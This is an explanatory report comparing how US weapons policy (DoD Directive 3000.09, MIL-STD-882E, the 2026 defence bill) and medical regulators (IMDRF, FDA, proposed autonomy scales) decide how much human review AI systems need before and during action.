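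The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted it, has published an annotated version of the January 2023 revision. Breaking Defense reported that the revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. In the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) says the core stayed the same.

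### Three classes of weapon

| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after switching it on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; sometimes nothing after launch | A homing missile fired at one aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself |
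| Autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing | A drone that searches for radars and attacks them |

Strictly, operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, but the directive treats some of them more leniently.

Semi-autonomous weapons come closest to review before action because a person has chosen the target, though that choice may come well before impact. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Operator-supervised weapons correspond to supervision during action. The directive has no class for audit after action.

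An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, even if the enemy has only a few. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* tests this definition with a swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the definition doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The directive also requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator, which helps a little. A commander who had written "this formation, in this valley, for the next half hour" would have answered most of the question in advance.

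The classes depend on intended use as well as on what the machine can do. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same hardware can therefore be semi-autonomous in one unit and autonomous in another. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if the military also intends to use it in an autonomous mode, and commanders need fresh approval to use a weapon outside its approved role. These rules are only a partial safeguard, because much still depends on a software setting and an order not to change it.

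### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires designers of all three classes to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it doesn't define the phrase. Just Security reports that US diplomats said in a 2016 statement at the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment.

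This argument is reasonable up to a point, because a ship's crew with nine seconds and a planner with three weeks can't sensibly follow the same rule. But an outsider can't show that a weapon falls short of a level that is undefined. The Pentagon could keep the general phrase and still require each programme to define it for its own weapon by stating who decides, with what information, and how long before the weapon fires.

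The requirement also concerns what the design allows, so a weapon may meet it even if the operator approves every proposal without looking at it. Other parts of the directive deal with conduct. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement.

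Several more concrete requirements help define the phrase. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data.

The directive makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. This is the closest it comes to an oversight threshold, and it contains no such thresholds itself. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. This expressly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. The people who review each weapon therefore have to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable for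 a given amount of protection.

The Pentagon's directive lets the military build autonomous weapons if the required officials approve, and it defines these as weapons that can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A Pentagon official was therefore wrong, in the usual sense of "in the loop", to tell NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

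### Who approves a weapon, and when

Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest US military officer. In a second review, before the weapon goes into use, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the officials verify results instead of plans.

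| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Testers have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour |
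| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, the data and the use |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |
| Listed only at this stage | Limits on time and area; risk to people and objects that are not targets | Operators can understand the system and switch its functions on and off |

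In most programmes, "formal development" starts only after the preliminary design review, so a laboratory can research and prototype an autonomous weapon without asking the three officials. "Fielding" includes sending a prototype to a real operation, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling its weapon an experiment.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. This list is sensible for AI, because an error rate measured in one setting may be useless in another. Its weak point is the word "substantially", because a service that retrains a model every week has to judge each time whether the change is big enough to require new reviews.

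The three officials are senior managers, and most of the expertise is at lower levels. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports them, with members from the Pentagon's policy, research, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. The group also advises services on whether a weapon needs review. Its role is only advisory, and every member must be a government employee or a serving member of the armed forces. The directive doesn't reserve a seat for an operator who has used a similar weapon or a specialist in harm to civilians, although any of the offices could send one.

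Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, Congress's research service knew of no weapon that had been through senior review, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps the services avoided proposing such weapons because they expected a refusal. Or they may have categorised their weapons so that no review was necessary. The first explanation would suggest that the policy works and the second that it doesn't, and the public evidence fits both.

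### The exemption for fast attacks

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review if nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode. Neither do autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

The exemption that matters most for ship defence covers weapons that select their own targets to stop an attack too fast or too large for people to handle one shot at a time. To qualify, the weapon must have an operator supervising it, target "materiel" (equipment) and not people, defend the local area, and protect a platform or base with personnel on it.

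These conditions match the reasoning about missile defence fairly well. But "materiel" seems to cover crewed aircraft as well as missiles, because the aircraft itself is equipment. A system that mistook a friendly jet for a missile could therefore have entered service without senior review. The crew of the USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake when they took two jets for hostile. The exemption would be safer if it separated targets that may carry people from those that cannot.

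A related exemption from review covers supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is neither fast nor large. Based on the comparison of losses in the previous section, this exemption is harder to justify than the one for defending a crewed ship, because the military loses only a machine if the weapon fires too late, but someone may die if it fires wrongly.

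Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on design, testing and legal review. Pentagon acquisition rules must also require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

### A drone goes through the flowchart

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that circles over an area for two hours, looks for enemy air-defence radars and dives into any that it finds. The idea is not new, since Israel's Harpy has attacked radars in much this way since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. The U.S. Department of Defense provides a flowchart for deciding whether such a weapon needs senior review, and the Army would answer its questions like this:

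- *Is it covered by an earlier approval, or meant only for semi-autonomous use?* No. It is new, and "enemy radars" is a type of target and not a specific group.
- *Is it a supervised weapon that defends people on a platform or base from fast or mass attacks on them?* No. It goes looking for targets.
- *Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels?* No.
- *Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?* No. It explodes.

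Because the answer to all four questions is "no", the drone needs the three officials' approval before development and again before fielding. A refusal at either stage stops the programme. Before development, the officials would have to be satisfied with what the drone does when the two hours are up and how it accounts for the risk to a hospital beside a radar. Before fielding, they would want results from realistic tests, which might include decoys that transmit like radars.

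Small changes to the plan can greatly change the review required. If an operator picks each radar on a screen before the drone dives, the drone becomes semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even with identical hardware. If the Army later adds supply trucks to the target list, the drone probably needs two new reviews, because trucks look like civilian vehicles and the earlier tests covered only radars. If the Navy mounts the drone on a ship and uses it under supervision to intercept incoming missiles, the exemption for fast attacks applies.

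The Army could also seek a waiver of the senior review. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for one. The directive does not define "urgent", set how long a waiver lasts or require that anyone outside the department be told. A waiver removes only the review and its checklist. The weapon must still be tested, designed for human judgement and examined by lawyers, but no senior official has to confirm any of this. The military will most want new weapons quickly during a war, so it would be useful for waivers to expire after, say, six months.

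### How much checking the software gets

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to have safety features in line with the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, which covers all kinds of military systems. Engineers assess hardware by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. According to the standard, this method is unsuitable for software because nobody can estimate from past data how likely a single software function is to fail. Engineers instead combine severity with how much control the software has.

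A catastrophic accident is one that could kill or permanently disable someone, cause irreversible environmental damage or cost at least $10 million. The categories below it are critical, marginal and negligible. One death is enough for the top category, so an accident that kills a mechanic falls in the same category as one that kills 200 airline passengers.

The numbers in the matrix run from 1, the most checking, to 5, none.

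| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts, and no one can reliably step in before the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: it acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or an operator must respond at once to what it displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: something or someone else must complete the command, or it informs critical decisions; independent backups exist in both cases | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
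| Influential: it informs an operator, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At level 2, they may skip analysing the code, and at level 3, they may also skip the detailed design. At level 4, they only run safety tests.

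If the software of a ship's gun that fires at missiles by itself made a mistake, it could kill aircrew, so the severity is catastrophic. If an operator would have no real chance to notice a wrong target and stop the gun in time, the software is autonomous and scores 1. The programme might argue that safeguards do have time to work, but that would make the software semi-autonomous, which also scores 1. Directive 3000.09 would class the same gun as "operator-supervised". The two documents use similar words for different things, and the standard applies the more searching test of whether anyone can step in before the accident.

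Software that forecasts when a helicopter gearbox will fail could also cause deaths if it misses a fault. But if mechanics keep inspecting gearboxes on the usual schedule, the software only influences them and scores 3. If the Army comes to trust the forecasts and halves the inspections, a fault the software misses is much more likely to go unnoticed, even though the code is the same. Engineers should then move the software up to a category that scores 2 or 1, but they will do so only if someone tells them that the inspections have been cut.

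The score sets the engineering work for a programme, but the programme can skip some of it to save money. If it skips the tasks for a score of 1, it must record the risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a case for accepting the risk. A representative of the weapon's users has to agree before anyone accepts a high risk. The services can also use a different matrix with formal approval.

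MIL-STD-882E takes the operator's role as given and works out how carefully to check the software around it. In terms of the rule for when review is worthwhile, this checking should lower the AI's error rate, p, but it has no direct effect on d, the chance that a reviewer corrects an error. The standard does discourage relying on people's alertness. Its order of preference starts with removing the hazard by design and ends with signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against using these last measures alone, so the operator's care alone is a poor safety case for a weapon.

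The matrix does not fit AI well. Analysing code works well for software that programmers write line by line, but a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its training, so reading its code would not reveal that it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in fog. Directive 3000.09 adds tests for AI, including whether engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

The matrix comes from the 2012 text of the standard. The current edition is the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which added material on reducing harm to civilians. At a conference in October 2024, Pentagon safety officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard and ranked them by priority. A full new edition, 882F, would follow only if a joint committee recommended it and the Pentagon's standards council approved. 882F does not appear to have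 come out by early December 2026.

### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 would mostly not cover the building example from the first section. Suppose a commander approves the AI's proposal and an aircraft drops a guided bomb. The directive covers the bomb, which is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target. It does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", which would normally include software running at a headquarters.

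The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets already selected. The directive's requirements for testing, clear controls and auditable data apply if those functions run inside a missile launcher, but may not apply if they run on a server that feeds the launcher, even though the effect on the people at the target is the same.

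Just Security expects the gap to grow as AI agents start to plan multi-step operations and propose courses of action to commanders. Autonomy might then lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon, and much of it would fall outside a policy on weapons. The directive also excludes cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber weapons and that the department saw no need to add them.

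Deleting the exclusion would not by itself require senior review of targeting software that waits for a person's approval, because such software would count as semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons skip that review. The software would have to meet useful testing and design requirements, but no senior official would have to ask whether officers can properly examine 1,000 proposals in a day. The directive was designed around the fear of weapons that choose their own targets, so it does much less to prevent a person from approving whatever the machine has chosen.

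The law of war still applies to every strike, as do rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. A commander must take precautions to spare civilians whether a person or software proposed the strike. But these rules govern the strike itself, and they don't require anyone to test the software first or measure how often its users disagree with it.

### What other wordings would require

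Other governments describe the human role differently. In 2022, the UK's defence ministry said it opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle, and accepted that this involvement may be either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. In 2019, Australia described to other governments a "system of control" that runs from legal review and design, through training and rules of engagement, to an assessment after the weapon's use.

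Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. These would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people, and would allow others only within strict limits. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and applied it to individual attacks.

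| Wording | What it would require that the others would not |
|---|---|
| US: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Named senior officials approve many autonomous weapons twice |
| UK: "context-appropriate human involvement" | People take an actual part at every stage, in a form that suits the use |
| Australia: "system of control" | Every link in a chain of ordinary military controls works, including assessment after use |
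| ICRC: bans and limits | No autonomous weapon targets people, whatever the safeguards |
| Article 36: "meaningful human control" | A person has enough knowledge and control of each individual attack |

The radar-hunting drone shows the differences most clearly. The US would allow it after two approvals. The UK and Australia could probably allow it too if officers had set tight limits on its area, time and targets. Their wordings are so close that it is hard to find a weapon that one would permit and the other forbid. The ICRC would want the drone confined to military objects in places without civilians, with a person able to step in, so losing radio contact would be a serious problem. Under meaningful human control, much depends on what the commander knows. A ten-minute flight over a known radar battery might well be acceptable, but two hours over a whole province probably would not, because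 the commander could not foresee the individual attacks.

If the drone hunted soldiers instead of radars, the ICRC would want it banned outright. Directive 3000.09 contains no such ban, so the drone could enter service if the senior officials approved it and the lawyers found it lawful. This is one reason Human Rights Watch calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons.

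"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", as Just Security points out, and a treaty that swapped one for the other would change little. It matters more whether humans must oversee "the use of force" or each "individual attack". A state can exercise judgement over the use of force by approving a weapon and a mission. It can exercise control over an individual attack only if someone knows roughly what the weapon will hit, where and when. For missile defence, this would mean treating one incoming salvo, or a short watch, as the attack. Supporters of the "individual attack" wording need to say how long an attack may last, because otherwise a commander could switch a weapon on for a month and count that as one decision.

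### Changes under way in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

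Opinions differ on how much the revision matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary for details and told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz is less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His argument is persuasive for weapons that might hit the troops using them, but less so for errors that harm other people, such as the strike on the Minab school, because the military does not suffer most of the harm. Horowitz still thinks Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law.

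The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It keeps the directive's undefined phrase but asks the department to make sure that people *exercise* judgement, whereas the directive asks for designs that *allow* it. An officer who approves targets without looking at them would be a problem under the draft even if the software was well designed.

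The draft also makes the phrase more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Read strictly, the supervision requirement could rule out a drone that keeps searching for targets to attack after it loses radio contact, although Directive 3000.09 allows such drones with approval. The records would make audits after action far more useful. A proposed repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would do the same, because it could supply the error rates needed to apply the rule for review.

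Other clauses would write the senior review into law and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill would also stop the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, NOTUS reports. That clause would help fill the gap left by the directive, because it covers planning as well as weapons. Senator Mark Kelly, who contributed to the bill, wanted to keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, still see important gaps in the protection of civilians. The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

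It is unclear how much of this has survived. House and Senate negotiators agreed on a compromise text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its titles on procurement and research include sections on autonomy for uncrewed ships and autonomous defences against small drones. No section heading in those titles mentions human judgement, though the clauses could be in another title. Negotiators dropped proposals to limit the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). Until the bill becomes law, "appropriate levels of human judgment" remains a department policy, which the department can rewrite by itself.

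International rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over definitions. The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

According to Just Security, a group of government experts has met on the subject since 2016 and was still discussing draft text, including definitions, in 2025. The United States and Russia have both opposed a binding treaty. The convention's members work by consensus, so either country can block any text it dislikes. This favours flexible wording such as "appropriate" or "context-appropriate", which each army could interpret for itself. A limit on how long a weapon may search, or a ban on targeting people,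 would be harder to agree on but much easier to check.

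## How medicine classifies AI by the review it needs

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), agreed on a common way to rank software by risk in 2014. Governments were still arguing at the time about how to define an autonomous weapon. Regulators and researchers have since added several other schemes, some ranking software by the harm an error could do and others by how much it does without a person. A hospital cannot determine from any single scheme when a doctor must check the software's work.

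### The Forum's risk matrix

The 2014 matrix covers software that is itself a medical device and not part of a machine. It assigns the software a risk category based on how serious the patient's condition is and what people use the output for. Category IV carries the most risk.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
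|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is "critical" if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. An AI's output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it helps a doctor reach a diagnosis or identifies patients who need tests sooner. It "informs" management if it only adds options or background.

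Software that uses a brain scan to tell whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed is in category IV, because it diagnoses a critical condition. A clot-dissolving drug can save a patient with a clot but kill one with a bleed. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist would be in category II, if a cancer found at screening counts as serious rather than critical. Software that lists hay fever drugs for a doctor to choose from would be in category I.

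If a screening service removed the radiologist and sent women home on the mammogram software's reading alone, the software would be making the diagnosis and would move up to category III. Changing the human role doesn't always change the category, though. The stroke software stays in category IV whether a neurologist confirms every reading or none, because someone will act on the output within minutes either way. The category shows how dangerous an error would be, but not who should look for errors or whether anyone could still undo the harm after finding one.

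In January 2025 the Forum published another document on how to characterise medical device software and its risks. Unlike the 2014 matrix, it also covers software built into physical devices. Manufacturers are to describe the software's purpose, users, inputs and outputs in detail and work out the risks from that description. This should suit an insulin pump or a chatbot better than the matrix's nine boxes do, but the document has no new grid where a hospital could look up an answer.

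### When a doctor's check replaces the regulator's

The FDA has to settle an earlier question, which is whether the software counts as a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software does not if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
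2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not rely mainly on the software.

The stroke and mammogram tools fail immediately because they analyse images. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion.

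Under the fourth criterion, if a doctor can check the reasoning behind a recommendation, the FDA does not check the product before doctors start using it. The FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unexpected in the particular patient's data. In one of its examples, a tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease is not a device, because it names the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient matches them. A tool that ranks treatments for depression is a device, because it doesn't give the doctor the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify which studies best fit the patient.

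The criterion concerns what a doctor can check. Some developers may need to run usability tests, but none has to show that doctors read the explanation in practice, a weakness the criterion shares with Directive 3000.09. A doctor with forty patients to see may accept the top item on the list, and then neither the doctor nor the FDA has checked it.

Software that could otherwise escape the FDA's device rules is regulated when the decision it supports is urgent. The FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts risk for the next 24 hours. Software that chooses between physiotherapy-style care and a surgeon can escape the rules if the back pain is chronic, but not if it comes from a recent injury. A sepsis alarm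 is a device even if it uses only the medical record.

The agency's reasons are that a professional who must act at once is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. For the second it cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M.L. Cummings, so the evidence comes from outside medicine. The FDA therefore keeps urgent software under its own oversight. US weapons policy does nearly the opposite when it exempts fast ship defences from senior review, though not from testing. The FDA's logic seems sounder, because someone should check a system more thoroughly beforehand if nobody can check each of its decisions.

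The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", and neither did the 2022 version, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's examples suggest a broad meaning. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate and blood pressure counts as time-critical, although a warning based on daily readings would presumably leave a doctor some hours to think.

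Since the January 2026 revision, a time-critical use has failed the test's fourth criterion instead of its third. The 6 January version still contained a reference to the old approach, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight, and the FDA reissued the document on 29 January to delete it. Covington sees no change in the overall approach. The new reason for failing is better, though, because urgency weakens the doctor's check without making the recommendation more forceful.

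Another change, which may matter more in practice, applies to software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with bad options, but the doctor has nothing to compare the recommendation with. The guidance doesn't explain how to establish that only one option is appropriate, and the developer will usually be the first to decide.

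### Preparing an order and acting without approval

The FDA's test sorts software that makes recommendations. Newer systems also prepare orders, write to patients and start tasks. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published on 24 November, proposes a five-level scale for these systems. The scale classifies a particular action in a particular workflow, so one product can be at several levels.

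The table applies the scale to one task, adjusting the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The last column gives the closest match among the four levels of AI prescribing in a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which held a workshop on the subject in November 2025.

| Level | What the software does | Oversight level | PHTI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Shows the doctor the patient's home readings | Advice only | 1 |
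| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends doubling the dose; the doctor writes the order | Advice only | 2 |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Fills in the order and sends it once the doctor approves it for this patient | Review before action | 2 |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Raises the dose by itself, one step at most, if recent blood tests are normal | Supervision or audit | 3 |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Chooses and changes drugs over months as the patient responds | Supervision or audit | 4, if no clinician oversees it |

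Liu and Liu draw one of their two main boundaries between A1 and A2, where software starts to prepare orders that are ready to send. A doctor decides in both cases, but a doctor who writes an order still has to choose the drug and dose, while one who approves a finished order can do it with a click and miss that it is for 90 days instead of 30. From A2 upwards, the doctor's approval becomes the main safeguard, so Liu and Liu require it to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

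These conditions exclude some arrangements that a clinic might call review, even though a doctor signs every order. If the doctor approves forty dose changes with a "select all" button, the approval is not specific to any of them. If the screen shows the new dose but not the latest kidney test, the approval is hardly informed.

Software crosses the other boundary, from A2 to A3, when it may act without anyone approving the individual case at the time. If the dose change goes to the pharmacy at 6 p.m. unless the doctor objects, the software is at A3, because silence isn't explicit approval. It is also at A3 if a doctor signs a protocol in January and the software applies it to a patient in March, because nobody approves that patient's dose at the time. If the software can cut a dose immediately when a patient reports fainting but needs a doctor's approval to raise one, it is at A3 for lowering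 doses and A2 for raising them. That division seems sensible if a dose that is briefly too low does less harm than one that is too high.

Oversight can vary widely within A3. A nurse who can stop any dose change within the hour and a doctor who reads a sample of changes each month could both be overseeing an A3 system. Liu and Liu propose handling these differences separately from the level. An "automation scope of practice", modelled on the limits of what a nurse or pharmacist may do, would list what the software may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" would tie each permission to evidence from where the software runs, and the clinic would downgrade or suspend the software if those conditions failed. The paper's examples show how to classify systems but do not establish that any delegated action is safe.

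PHTI put recommending a dose and preparing the order at the same level, so their scale doesn't separate A1 from A2. They also treat autonomy as a goal, holding that AI's full value in treating high blood pressure requires progress to their Levels 3 and 4. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. PHTI's own evidence gives some reason to move slowly. Randomised trials have found that tools at Levels 1 and 2 help doctors follow guidelines and modestly lower blood pressure, and PHTI count these trials as support for moving to higher levels. However, clinicians made or approved the changes in those trials, so the results can show that the software's advice is useful but not what happens when nobody is there to reject bad advice. At Level 3, PHTI cite only pilots of coaching programmes, and they call Level 4 hypothetical. Their examples concern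 starting drugs and adjusting doses, and don't include renewing an unchanged prescription, as in Utah's pilot.

An earlier proposal, *Defining autonomy in medical AI* (2020), treated the intended degree of autonomy as a critical part of a system's risk and offered regulators a graded model. Liu and Liu instead base the level on who may carry out an action and whether someone has approved the case. Their levels are easier to check because an inspector can find out whether a doctor approved an order without first agreeing with the hospital about how risky the order was.

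### Judging software as medicine judges doctors

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the two axes of the FDA paper's risk grid. One axis rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The other runs from information that does not direct anyone, through output that directs an action and action under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. Unlike the Forum's matrix, the grid takes some account of whether a person is supervising.

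*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, lists examples from the FDA's paper. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A developer can't lower the risk rank by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. Tools for patients may rank higher than tools for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The FDA would also count needless referrals as harm, so software couldn't score well by sending everyone to hospital. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026)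 explains that over-referral wastes resources, causes anxiety and may erode trust.

The agency is considering competency-based evaluation, inspired by how doctors train and qualify. Developers would first test the finished product, not just the model inside it, in ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty and calculating doses. One area covers agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Innolitics lists "human checkpoints before irreversible actions" among the things the FDA wants to test in this area. No other scheme in this section links human review so directly to whether an action can be reversed.

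Evidence closer to real care would come next. The five options are tests on past patients' data, silent runs of the software alongside clinicians, tests with actors posing as patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study. Riskier devices would need more evidence, but not every device would need a prospective study. If a question has no single right answer, the standard might be a clinician panel's consensus or a median clinician's performance.

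The case for this approach is that nobody can test an open-ended chatbot on every question a patient might ask, and medicine doesn't test doctors on everything either. But an exam is informative about a doctor partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can work out a child's dose after kidney failure will rarely overlook that the child has stopped breathing. Software might, so passing is weaker evidence of how it will handle situations outside the test. A faulty model can also repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it.

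The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, because a study before release captures only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The company sells regulatory services to device makers and has argued for this approach since 2024, so it has a stake in the outcome. Its argument is good for errors that monitoring finds quickly but poor for rare fatal ones, which monitoring may find only after several patients have died.

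There are also legal objections. Lenz, a device regulation expert, thinks the controls after release may require new legal powers, although the testing before release appears to fit existing processes. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts expect confusion among regulators and question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States license doctors in the United States, so software that has to qualify like a doctor could end up regulated by both the states and the FDA. Digital Health Insights points out that it is also unclear who would be liable when software performs as well as the average clinician and still harms someone.

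The government has not really answered these objections. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, states that the paper is not draft guidance and does not address whether its ideas fit the agency's existing powers. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the aim was to understand the challenges and "inform the development of future guidance". That fairly describes a discussion paper, but the FDA will need to answer the objections before it can require any of the paper's ideas.

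### A pilot route to patients

Some AI products can reach patients before the FDA has authorised them. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the agency selects manufacturers of digital health devices and agrees not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement for authorisation before sale. The devices must be for care that ACCESS, a US government payment programme for chronic disease, is expected to cover. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for these uses. Manufacturers must collect and report data on how the devices perform. FDA slides show that a manufacturer may also ask the agency not to enforce its regulations on informed consent and ethics boards. The agency plans to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

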